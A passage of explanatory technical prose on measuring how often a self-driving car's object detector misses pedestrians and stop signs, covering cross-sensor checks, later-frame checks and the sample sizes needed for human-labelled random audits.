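All these counts depend on knowing when the detector was wrong. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues got the position of every cone from the simulator, and Herd and colleagues got the positions of people from human labels. A car on the road has neither source. When its detector misses a pedestrian, the output is the same as for an empty street. If the car counts that frame as a success, each unnoticed error increases confidence in the detector.

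Indicators that need no labels are only partly useful. A car can count its low-confidence outputs, but a detector may miss a person without producing one. Driver interventions reveal some errors, but an attentive driver may brake before it is clear whether the system would have braked.

Another sensor can serve as a reference if its errors differ from those of the sensor being checked. Suppose a car passes 1,000 pedestrians. The camera misses 20 and the lidar misses 50, including 15 of the 20 that the camera missed. Of the 950 pedestrians that the lidar finds, the camera misses only five, so its miss rate appears to be about 0.5% when it is really 2%. Later images can also serve as a reference. If the camera recognises a stop sign at 20 metres, the sign was also there at 80 metres, and the car can check whether the detector missed it then. But this check cannot reveal a sign that the camera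 never recognised.

For a sound estimate, people have to label a random sample of recordings, including those in which the detector detected nothing. The workload can be manageable for a single failure rate. If a car passes a stop sign every 10 kilometres at an average of 50 km/h, the 1,497 signs needed to support a limit of 0.2% at 95% confidence would appear in about 300 hours of video. If fog occurs in one journey in 1,000, a separate estimate for fog would need about 300,000 hours of randomly chosen video. The team can avoid most of that work by using weather records to find foggy journeys and sampling randomly from them. It must not use the detector's own outputs to choose the recordings, because the journeys on which the detector flagged nothing unusual may contain the errors that matter most.
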